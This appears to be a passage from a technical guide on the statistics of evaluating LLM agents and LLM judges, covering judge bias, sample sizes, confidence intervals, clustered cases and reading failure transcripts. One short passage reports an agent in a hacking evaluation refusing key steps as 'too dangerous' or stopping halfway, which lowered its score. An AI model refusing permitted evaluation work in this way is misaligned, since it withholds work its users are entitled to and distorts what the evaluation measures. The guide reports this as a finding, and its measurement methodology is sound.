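Even random grading errors shrink the measured gap between two versions, in addition to adding noise. Suppose an LLM judge fails 5% of good replies and passes 20% of bad ones. A version with a true success rate of 90% will score 87.5% on average, and one with a true rate of 93% will score 89.75%. The 3-point gap shrinks to 2.25 points, and adding cases makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 3. If the judge is also biased toward a feature of one version, such as longer replies, the gap can disappear or reverse.

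Anand measured how much such preferences limit a comparison. The study is a single-author preprint, and its data and code are available only on request, so the numbers need confirmation. In the main experiment, 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) answered questions from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Nine LLM judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand chose the questions in a fourth set because systems differed widely on them.

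Anand then separated the reasons why scores differ. Some systems are better than others. Some questions suit a particular system, but this effect averages out over many questions. A judge that is harsh to every system lowers all the scores equally, which doesn't affect a comparison. But a judge may also favour a particular system on every question. Adding questions measures this preference more precisely but doesn't reduce it, so only adding judges can average it out.

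As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a single judge approaches

*S* / (*S* + *J*)

where *S* is the variance due to real differences between systems and *J* is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems. If *S* is four times *J*, the ceiling is 0.8, the conventional minimum for reliable measurement. The existence of a ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on the questions, the systems and the judges.

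| Set of questions | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 questions and three runs. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one and a second copy of a model already on the panel, served by another provider. Anand therefore treats the results from the six current models as the main ones. With any one of those six as the judge, three of the four sets can reach 0.8, and the fourth falls slightly short, though the uncertainty range for its estimate (0.68 to 0.87) includes 0.8. However, the six come from only two companies, and the ceilings describe differences among a wide range of systems, which are easier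 to separate than systems of similar quality.

The judges' instructions mattered as much as the choice of judges. Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for some questions. With the same eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Under the new instructions, two judges and 30 questions gave a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge and 77 questions.

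The ceiling almost disappeared when the judges chose the better of two answers, rising to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), although this experiment had only 11 systems and four judges. But in pairwise scoring, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. The team can deal with this by showing each pair in both orders. The team still needs many cases, because even with 500 questions and both orders, one judge could distinguish only differences of about 10 points.

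High reliability means that other judges would agree, but they could all be wrong. On news summaries, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with expert rankings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Judges can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and adding more judges won't remove it.

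### Correcting a judge with human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows such a shared bias producing a false result. Trained raters had scored 860 essays by students learning English and found no significant difference in quality between the four essay topics (*p* = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges from six providers, which agreed with the human raters well enough to meet the usual standard for "substantial agreement". The average scores nevertheless showed a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays on one topic.

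The remedy, prediction-powered inference, needs a person to grade a random sample of the cases that the judge has graded. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 conversations, and a person checks 100 of them. The person fails eight that the judge passed and passes two that it failed. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected rate is 84%. Because the correction comes from only 100 conversations, the method includes its uncertainty in the result, giving a 95% interval from about 78% to 90%. Without the correction, the interval would have run from 88% to 92% and probably missed the true value.

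To compare two versions, the person grades the same sample of cases for both, because the judge's error may differ between them. Arawjo illustrates this with constructed data in which a new prompt improves a tool's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge is biased toward long answers. The judge's scores alone showed no real difference (−0.08 points). After a correction based on 15 human grades per version, the estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 60 random draws, the correction changed the verdict in about 63% of them.

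With the essays, correction removed the false finding (*p* = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different essays in the human sample, a false finding survived 3.7% of the time. The human grades alone did equally well on this measure. What the judge adds is precision, and the amount depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its scores and the human ones. If a person grades *n* of *N* cases, the combined result is worth about

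*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human grades. With 30 human grades, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 47. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that level of correlation and not worth using below 0.2. The paper recommends at least 30 human grades per version.

The sample has to be random, and if the team also uses its cases to improve the judge's instructions, the judge will look more accurate than it is. The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 scores, false findings were most common when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

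Before a team relies on a judge, it can test whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does this with cases that at least three people have graded. It repeatedly replaces one person's grade with the judge's and measures how much disagreement rises. By default, a judge passes if the rise is clearly less than 10%. About 100 cases were often enough. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that works for checking refunds may be poor at judging empathy.

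## How many cases a verdict needs

Once the team has fixed its broken cases and graders, the main remaining uncertainty comes from which cases happened to end up in the set. More cases reduce that uncertainty, and how many the team needs depends on the verdict. The formulas below assume independent cases and one trial per case.

### Estimating a pass rate

Suppose the shop's team wants to know its agent's pass rate to within a margin *ε*. For 95% confidence, it sets 1.96 standard errors equal to *ε* and solves for the number of cases:

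*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *ε*²

Here *p* is the pass rate the team expects, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) applies this formula to a system expected to pass 80% of the time. Measuring its pass rate to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 cases.

The team has to guess *p* before it has any results. If it has no idea, it can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 385 cases. If it expects 90%, it needs only 139. The margin matters more than the guess, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Measuring an 80% pass rate to within 1 point would take more than 6,000 cases.

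To show that a release clears a bar, the team needs enough cases to distinguish the true pass rate *p* from the bar *b*:

*n* = (1.645√(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − *b*)²

The 1.645 limits the risk of approving a system that is exactly on the bar to 5%. The 0.84 gives a system whose true pass rate is above the bar an 80% chance of being approved. With a bar of 85%, a system with a true pass rate of 90% needs about 280 cases, and one with a true pass rate of 88% needs about 820. If the true rate is only a fraction of a percentage point above the bar, the set would have to be impractically large, and the team should decide on other grounds.

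### Comparing two versions

When two versions run on the same cases, the difference on each case is +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is the true difference *δ*. Their squares are 1 for discordant cases and 0 for the rest, so the average square is *d*, the share of discordant cases. The variance of the differences is therefore *d* − *δ*², and Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

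*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

A measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall below the threshold half the time. If the true difference were 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it would rise to 80%.

If a new version is 20 points better and the two versions disagree on 30% of the cases, the team needs about 51 cases. If it is 5 points better and they disagree on 15%, the team needs about 463. Detecting the smaller gain takes about nine times as many cases, even though the two versions disagree less often.

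The team can estimate *d* from an earlier comparison. If it has none, it can run the old version twice and count the cases that change. In the shop's evaluation, *d* was 16 out of 200, or 8%. At that rate, the team would need about 690 cases to detect a true lead of 3 points. With 200, it would detect such a lead only about one time in three, so the inconclusive result for version B is unsurprising even if B is better.

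The same formula, solved for *δ*, gives the minimum detectable difference of a set:

*δ* = 2.8√(*d* / (*n* + 7.84))

The following table gives this difference in percentage points, assuming a two-sided test with a 5% threshold, an 80% chance of detection, one trial per case and independent cases.

| Cases | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None | 29 |
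| 50 | None | 16 | 20 |
| 100 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 500 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

"None" means that even if the new version won every discordant case, the set would be too small to detect its lead reliably. The formula is approximate and slightly overstates what the smallest set can detect. With 20 cases, the mid-p McNemar test would detect the 29-point difference about 71% of the time, not 80%.

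Comparing more than two versions takes more cases. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and chance would often make at least one pair look different at a 5% threshold. Arawjo recommends the Šidák procedure for confidence intervals on many pairs at once. It makes each comparison stricter so that the risk of a false alarm across all the pairs stays at 5%. With 28 pairs, the 1.96 in the formula rises to about 3.12, and the team needs twice as many cases to detect the same difference.

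A team may also want to show that the new version is not worse on average. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, since a very small set would rarely find a significant difference between any two versions. The team should instead choose the largest drop it would accept, *m*, and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. If the versions are in fact equally good, this takes about

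*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² *d* / *m*²

cases. With 8% discordant cases, the shop's team could rule out a drop of 5 points with about 200 cases, but it would need more than 1,200 to rule out a drop of 2.

### Ruling out a failure

If the agent never reveals a customer's address in *n* test conversations, the team can work out how common such leaks could still be. With a true leak rate of *p*, all *n* conversations are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

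(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean conversations, the team can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%. After 200, the limit is 1.5%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean conversations.

If one of *n* conversations leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 474 conversations to support "below 1%". An agent may also fail the test even though its true leak rate is below 1%. If it leaks on average once in 200 conversations, which is half the permitted rate, a run of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no leaks. For that chance to reach 80%, the agent's true rate has to be below about one in 1,300.

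The rule also requires the grader to catch every leak. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and the claim requires 375 conversations with no detected leaks. Repeating the same 30 conversations ten times doesn't count as 300, because a leak may depend on something no customer says in those 30.

### What the published advice can support

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 cases, arguing that early changes have large effects. The formula supports this. If a rewritten prompt raises the pass rate from 40% to 70%, and the two versions disagree on 40% of the cases, about 27 cases are enough to detect the gain. But a team with 20 cases should expect to miss a 10-point improvement or overstate it. The smallest lead that can be significant in a set of 20 is five cases to none, or 25 points, so any significant result would be at least two and a half times the true gain.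 Anthropic says that mature agents may need larger and more difficult sets to detect smaller effects.

Its advice to draw these cases from real failures creates another problem. If the agent fails some of them only half the time, about half of those will pass on the next run even if nobody has changed anything. The team therefore has to rerun the old version on the finished set rather than assume it scores zero.

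Husain and Shankar report that the set a team reruns at every change often grows to 100 cases or more. They are describing practice, and they let coverage determine the final size. The main purpose of such a set is to show when a particular workflow has stopped working, and 100 cases can do that. The minimum detectable difference at that size is between 9 and 15 points, which is too large to show that one version is slightly better than another.

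They also recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per failure mode to build and check an LLM judge, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in the final test where possible. A test of that size is enough to identify a poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge catches 36 of 40 failures, the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate runs from 77% to 96%.

Miller's recommendation of at least 1,000 cases depends on assumptions that may not fit a given system. The formula gives 969 questions for detecting a difference of 3 points if the variance of the differences is 1/9. That figure assumes no randomness in how a model answers each question. With the randomness Miller assumes in another example, the variance is 4/9 and the team needs about 3,900 questions. The shop's two versions agree 92% of the time, so its team would need only 690 cases.

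A team can also determine the size by experiment. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) generated multiple-choice questions about pieces of music. To find out how many questions a user should run, they drew ten random subsets at each of several sizes and tested several models on them. They shifted the scores to create gaps of known size, and recorded the smallest gap that was statistically significant for every pair of models. That gap was 30 points with 15 questions, 12 with 75, 6 with 300 and 2 with 1,500.

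These figures are too optimistic for someone who runs the test once. The experiment compared ten scores per model, so the result for 300 questions draws on up to 3,000. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the questions, a single run of 300 can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, not 6.

### Error bars for small sets

The usual confidence interval fails on small sets because it uses the observed score to estimate how much scores vary. When luck pushes the score toward 100%, the interval narrows, so the luckiest results look the most certain. If an agent's true pass rate is 90% and the set has 20 cases, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time. Nearly all the misses are runs in which the agent passes every case.

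The Wilson interval includes every possible true pass rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For each possible rate, it calculates the expected variation from that rate instead of from the observed score. In the same example, the interval contains the true rate 96% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show that the usual confidence interval extends past 100% when an imperfect score is above about 84% on 20 cases, or about 96% on 100 cases. They decline to name a size at which the formula becomes safe, because that depends on the circumstances and is hard to know in advance. The better methods do no worse on large sets, so a team can always use them.

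Arawjo ran simulations for sets of 15 to 100 cases, using both artificial data and samples from real benchmark results. For pass/fail grades, the recommendations are:

- the Wilson interval for a single pass rate
- the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two versions on the same cases
- the mid-p McNemar test for a p-value.

The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the results before applying the usual formula. If a new version gains six cases out of 20 and loses none, the usual interval for its lead runs from 10 to 50 points, and the Bonett–Price interval from 5 to 50. The correction matters less as the set grows. For the shop's 200 cases, both intervals run from about −1 to +7.

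Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. Arawjo tested it and found that the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute. Both papers advise against using the bootstrap on small sets. This popular method resamples the observed cases thousands of times and measures how much the score varies, but it can't create kinds of case that the sample lacks. In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass/fail data, no version of the bootstrap produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference 95% of the time, even with 100 cases.

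Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. The cutoff is a judgement only loosely based on the simulations, but it is sensible, because with ten cases the team will learn more from reading every transcript than from calculating an interval.

### Subgroups

Dividing an evaluation set by topic leaves fewer cases for judging each one. If the shop's 200 cases cover ten topics equally, such as refunds, cancellations and late deliveries, the team has 20 cases per topic. Even if the agent's true pass rate is 90% on all ten, at least one topic will score 80% or lower by chance about three times in four, and 75% or lower about one time in three. A team that rewrites its instructions for the worst topic will then often see that topic's score rise even if the new instructions made no difference.

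The team needs far more cases to get reliable results for each topic. If 15% of cases are discordant, detecting a 10-point drop in one topic takes about 110 cases on that topic, or 1,100 for all ten. Public benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, originally had around 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out that some categories contained fewer than three. They advise calculating uncertainty separately for each part of a benchmark, because a large benchmark can still give imprecise results for its parts.

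A team that can't manage 1,100 cases can choose in advance the one or two topics that need a separate verdict and give those more cases. When it calculates the overall pass rate, it has to weight each topic by its share of real conversations so that the extra cases don't distort the result. The remaining topics can keep a few cases each, which may reveal that something has broken but are too few for a reliable pass rate.

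### Near-duplicates

Cases that resemble one another also make a set smaller than it looks. Suppose the team takes 20 real conversations and makes ten variants of each by changing names, products and amounts. It has 200 cases, but an agent that misreads the refund policy will probably fail all ten variants of the same refund request. For clusters of *m* cases, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

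where *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, the variants behave like unrelated cases and the set is worth 200. If *ρ* is 1, every cluster passes or fails as a whole and the set is worth 20. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 cases are worth about 36.

The effect of clustering varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare standard errors that allow for clusters with ones that ignore them. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error that allowed for clusters was only 1.1 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large, so the questions were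 equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a team can predict this loss before running an evaluation. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals didn't widen to reflect this and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

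The correlation within a template was about 0.74. By the formula above, 100 problems from ten templates would be worth about 13 independent problems, and the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large as for 100 independent problems. The measured standard deviation was 3.5 times as large. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. GSM-Symbolic has a limited number, so samples of 100 templates overlapped heavily, which made their scores vary less. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

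In SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu estimated this effect from the published results of ten systems. The estimate was within 3% of the typical result for 119 other systems, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects, but the effect varied much more for individual systems.

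A team should therefore record the source of every case and estimate *ρ* from earlier results. If it has no earlier results and the clusters are of similar size, the simplest safe method is to average the results within each cluster and treat each average as one observation. To compare two versions, it should average the differences in the same way, because a change to the agent may help or harm all the variants of a case together.

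This works only if there are enough clusters. Qiu also tried to measure the uncertainty by resampling whole projects within the evaluated set. With tasks from two projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Two projects provide very little information about how much projects differ, however many tasks each contains.

Variants are still useful. If an agent grants a refund to a polite customer but refuses an angry one, ten variants of the same request will show this, while ten unrelated requests may not.

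### Choosing a few informative cases

Near-duplicates waste part of a large set, so a team might try to keep only the cases that contribute most. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this for several public benchmarks in *tinyBenchmarks*. They estimated a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 330 questions.

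The method depends on the results of earlier models. The simplest form groups questions that the same models answered correctly, picks one question to represent each group, and weights it by the size of the group. A more elaborate form uses item response theory, which school examiners use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Maia Polo and colleagues use its estimates to predict a new model's results on the questions it hasn't answered.

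The savings can be large when a benchmark is expensive to run and already has results from many models. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, running one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, could cost more than $10,000. The method's weakness is that it assumes new models fail in the same patterns as old ones. *Anchor Points* (2023), which introduced the grouping method, acknowledges this assumption and the lack of a rigorous theory for choosing the earlier models. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the patterns can change over time and that grouping can be unreliable for a model that specialises in one field.

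Later work has improved the method without removing this dependence. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) kept the questions that the two older methods selected but predicted the full score with a regression fitted to the earlier models' results. This improved the predictions of both methods. They also warn that predictions from item response theory vary a lot, which makes the rankings less accurate. Their own way of selecting questions favours those that predict the total score but don't duplicate one another. It generally did better than the older methods when it had results from 30 earlier models, but performed poorly when it had very few.

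Choosing the most informative cases one by one can also leave gaps in coverage. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for a formula to fit data, compared several ways of choosing 50 tasks. The tasks with the highest information scores reproduced the full results much less accurately than a selection that also accounted for coverage.

These methods have two drawbacks for the shop. The team has only a few earlier versions of its agent, far fewer than the 30 models in the successful experiments. The methods also treat all cases that every earlier version passed as interchangeable, so a selection based on grouping would keep only one of them. If the next version can no longer cancel orders, the team has probably discarded the case that would have revealed it. A small selection can save money while developers are trying out ideas, but the team should run the full set before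 a release.

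## How many failures people can read

Every full run leaves a pile of failed trials, and the time people have to read them also limits the size of the set. The team can work out this limit as a budget:

failures to read = cases × failure rate × trials per case

hours = failures × minutes per transcript / 60

Suppose 20% of cases fail, the team runs each case once, and a transcript takes ten minutes to read. A set of 100 cases then produces 20 failures, which one person can read in about three hours. A set of 500 produces 100 failures, which would take about 17 hours to read for every candidate version, and in practice most of them would go unread.

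The time it takes to read a transcript varies most. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide to running machine-learning projects, allows one minute for each misclassified picture, so 100 errors take less than two hours. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes eight minutes per agent transcript in a cost estimate. *Transect* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes transcripts that run to hundreds of pages, and one evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading that many tokens at an ordinary speed would take roughly four months of full-time work.

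*AI Evals*, a longer guide by Husain and Shankar, advises people reading long transcripts to look for the first thing that went wrong, because later mistakes often follow from it. It also suggests that the reviewing software show the conversation and hide each tool's output until the reader asks for it.

Repeated trials also increase the number of failures to read. With four trials per case, the set of 100 produces 80 failures instead of 20. Many will be the same mistake on the same case, so the team can read one failed trial per case. If a case passed some trials and failed others, comparing one of each shows what the agent did differently.

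### What readers find

You can't tell from a 90% pass rate whether the failures have one cause or twenty. In Ng's example, an app that finds pictures of cats sometimes mistakes dogs for cats, and a developer proposes a fix that will take a month. Ng would first look at 100 of the app's errors and count the dogs. If dogs account for 5% of the errors, a perfect fix would raise accuracy from 90% to only 90.5%. If they account for half, the fix could raise it to 95%.

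People who read failures also find unfair grades. Anthropic's standard is that "failures should seem fair", meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case in τ²-Bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the case's author had foreseen. Someone has to decide whether to count that as a pass.

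Sometimes the grade is correct but people misunderstand what it measures. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score on a hacking exercise. In several low-scoring transcripts, the agent refused key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. The score therefore reflected the agent's willingness as well as its skill. A keyword search could not reliably count these refusals, because some contained no obvious keyword.

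Faulty cases matter more as a system improves. In another of Ng's examples, a system has a 10% error rate, and wrong labels cause 6% of the errors. Correcting the labels would change the error rate by only 0.6 points, which is hardly urgent. Once the error rate falls to 2%, the same 0.6 points make up 30% of the errors.

Correcting only the failures biases the score upward, because cases wrongly graded as passes stay uncorrected. Ng says people do this because it is easier to check 20 failures than 980 passes. He accepts the bias when a team is only developing a product, but not when it needs an unbiased measure of accuracy.

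Passes also help readers interpret the failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that discuss a question over several rounds before answering. Of 500 discussions that ended in the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successes and 35% of failures, but the groups kept to a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes. Someone who read only failures might spend weeks on the reasoning errors, although these did little to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

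Some problems have no grader. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but doesn't include a tracking link. The agent may have no tool for fetching one, but the guide still advises readers to write the problem down, because the missing link makes the product less useful whether or not the model caused it.

### A part to read and a part to leave unread

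A team that wants the precision of a large set without reading every error can divide the set in two. Ng proposes this for a development set, the cases that developers use while they improve a system. The developers read the errors in the "Eyeball" part and use the "Blackbox" part only for automatic scoring. In his example, a system gets 20% of 5,000 cases wrong, or 1,000 errors. The developers have time to read about 100, so they randomly choose 500 cases for the Eyeball part, which should contain about that many errors, and put the other 4,500 in the Blackbox part.

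The size of the Eyeball part depends on how many errors the developers need to see. The table below gives Ng's guidance and two calculations that help explain it. The third column gives the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of a failure mode that appears in 20% of the failures read. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one example of a failure mode that causes 5% of all failures.

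| Failures read | Ng's view | True share of a mode seen in 20% of them | Chance of seeing a 5% mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very small, but better than nothing | 6% to 51% | 40% |
| 20 | A rough sense of the main sources of error | 8% to 42% | 64% |
| 50 | A good sense | 11% to 33% | 92% |
| 100 | A very good sense | 13% to 29% | 99% |

Readers can name the biggest problems from 20 failures but can't reliably rank them. A hundred failures are enough to do both. Ng has seen people analyse as many as 500 failures but rarely more than 1,000. A better system needs a larger Eyeball part, since one that fails 5% of the time needs about 2,000 cases to produce 100 failures. The guidance applies to tasks people do well, because on other tasks a reader can't tell why the system failed.

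The unread part also shows whether the developers have overfitted the system, meaning they have tuned it to particular cases instead of improving it in general. After reading that the shop's agent mishandled a refund for a broken kettle, a developer might add an instruction about kettles. The agent will then pass that case but still fail an unread one about a broken lamp. Ng treats it as a warning sign when the score rises much faster on the read part than on the unread part. He recommends replacing the read part with new cases or with some from the unread part.

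Because developers use the unread part's scores to choose between versions, they can overfit it too, although more slowly. Ng therefore keeps a separate test set that he does not use for those choices. If the whole set is too small to split into read and unread parts, he would read all of it and accept the greater risk of overfitting.

### When to stop reading

Ng's numbers are rules of thumb. An alternative is to keep reading until nothing new turns up, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method social scientists developed in the 1960s. As Lu and colleagues describe it, researchers label incidents in their material, group the labels into categories and revise the categories as they collect more. They stop when new material no longer changes the categories.

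Husain and Shankar advise developers of AI products to annotate at least 30 transcripts by hand, writing free-form notes on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. A coding agent should search the remaining transcripts for similar problems only after this step, because its early guesses could bias the developer's judgement. They recommend reviewing at least 100 transcripts, and continuing as long as further transcripts reveal new failure modes or change existing ones.

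The team can check these numbers with the reasoning behind the rule of three. If a failure mode occurs in a share *q* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Someone who reads 100 transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 3% of conversations, and a 63% chance for one that occurs in 1%. With 30 transcripts, the chance is 96% for a failure that occurs in 10% of conversations but only 60% for one that occurs in 3%. Samples of these sizes are therefore large enough to find common problems, but a 95% chance of seeing a 1% failure requires about 300 transcripts. A reader has to see a problem at least twice to recognise it as recurring, and the chance of seeing a 3% failure at least twice in 100 transcripts is about 80%.

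These figures assume that someone reads every transcript. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say that an agent can pick out the most informative transcripts from a pool of about 100, so a person no longer has to read them all in order. This saves time, but the figures then hold only if the agent notices the failure.

Reading only the failures is more efficient than reading every transcript. If 15% of conversations fail, a failure mode that occurs in 1% of conversations accounts for one failure in 15. Reading 30 failures gives an 87% chance of finding it, the same as reading all 200 transcripts they came from. But this works only for problems that the graders catch, because a failure that nobody thought to grade will be among the passes.

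Pitre and colleagues labelled 3,211 failed discussions with 11 middle-level failure categories and 26 detailed ones, then drew random samples of different sizes to measure how many categories appeared in each. Samples of 50 contained all the middle-level categories and 80.8% of the detailed ones. Samples of 200 contained 91.9% of the detailed categories, samples of 500 contained 95.4%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99.2%. The rarest category, sycophancy, occurred in only one discussion, so a sample of 500 would miss it more than four times out of five.

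This supports the view that a few dozen failures are enough for an outline. However, the experiment started with a finished list of categories, and a category counted as found if the sample contained a single example of it. A person who starts without a list has to notice each problem and name it, which probably takes more examples.

A run of transcripts with no new failure modes is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 50 such transcripts, the rule of three implies that undiscovered modes could still occur in about 6% of conversations. The Good–Turing estimate is more direct. It divides the number of failure modes seen exactly once by the number of transcripts read. If four modes have appeared only once in 100 transcripts, the team should expect about four new ones in the next hundred. For a severe failure such as leaking an address, even a very low estimate doesn't justify stopping,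 and the team has to search for that failure specifically.

Saturation also depends on the reader. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators separately labelled what went wrong, and where, in 536 cases. A fourth then reviewed the evidence and their labels and made the final decision. All three had fully matched that decision in only 35% of cases, and none had in 19%. This standard was strict, since a match required the same categories, main category and location, but the fourth annotator also found 123 problems that all three had missed.

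*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality. This makes the labels more consistent, but the expert may repeatedly miss the same kind of problem. A second person can check for this by labelling some of the same transcripts without seeing the expert's notes.

Saturation doesn't last, because the product and its users change. *AI Evals* recommends a fresh review of at least 100 transcripts after any major change, and reports that teams typically do one every two to four weeks.

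### Reading changes or a sample

A team with more failures than it can read might read only the cases whose result changed. At eight minutes each, Version B's five new failures would take 40 minutes to read. In a regression set, the changed cases include nearly everything of interest.

Reading only the cases that B failed and A passed is a poor way to learn what is wrong with the agent. B failed 20 cases, and A had already failed 15 of them. If nobody has read those 15, three-quarters of B's known failures remain unexplained, including any caused by a broken grader. A case that both failed may also have failed for different reasons. For example, A may have refused a valid refund that B issues twice. The team is less likely to miss such a change if it records which grader marked each trial as a failure and rereads a case when a different grader does so.

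Alternatively, the team can read a random sample of the failures. How precise the result is depends mainly on the number of failures read, not the total. Thirty failures chosen at random from 300 reveal the common problems about as well as thirty chosen from 60. The team can therefore use a large set without reading every failure, as long as it accepts that it will miss rare ones. If a failure mode causes three of the 300 failures, a random sample of 30 has a 73% chance of missing all three.

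Targeted searches can find some of these. *AI Evals* suggests looking at unusually long conversations, repeated attempts, complaints, and cases that a classifier has flagged. Each of these signals misses some problems. For example, a classifier is more likely to flag problems it already recognises, and complaints leave out problems that users don't report. The guide therefore recommends including some random transcripts in every batch. The team should count failure modes separately for the random and targeted transcripts, because targeted searches make the problems they look for seem more common than they are.

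More elaborate sampling may not be worth the effort. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing transcripts for an automated analysis of programming agents. No method was consistently best. Simple random sampling reached saturation in the fewest batches, while a method that considered the categories already found missed fewer rare categories but took longer.

### Letting a model read

A language model can read every transcript when there are too many for people to read. The simplest approach, which Dubois and colleagues describe, is to paste a transcript into a chat window and ask why the agent failed. Lu and colleagues tested a more systematic approach with AutoTraceGT, a program that imitates grounded theory. One model labels what happens in each transcript and attaches a short quotation as evidence. Another groups the labels from a batch of 30 transcripts into categories. A third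 merges these with the categories from earlier batches. The program stops when two batches in a row add very few new categories.

The researchers compared the result with failure modes that human experts had already identified in three benchmarks covering simulated household tasks, research questions and online shopping. They also had the same model read as many transcripts as would fit into one prompt.

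| Benchmark | Experts' failure modes found by AutoTraceGT | Found in a single pass | Individual failures explained by AutoTraceGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 75% | 60% | 82% |
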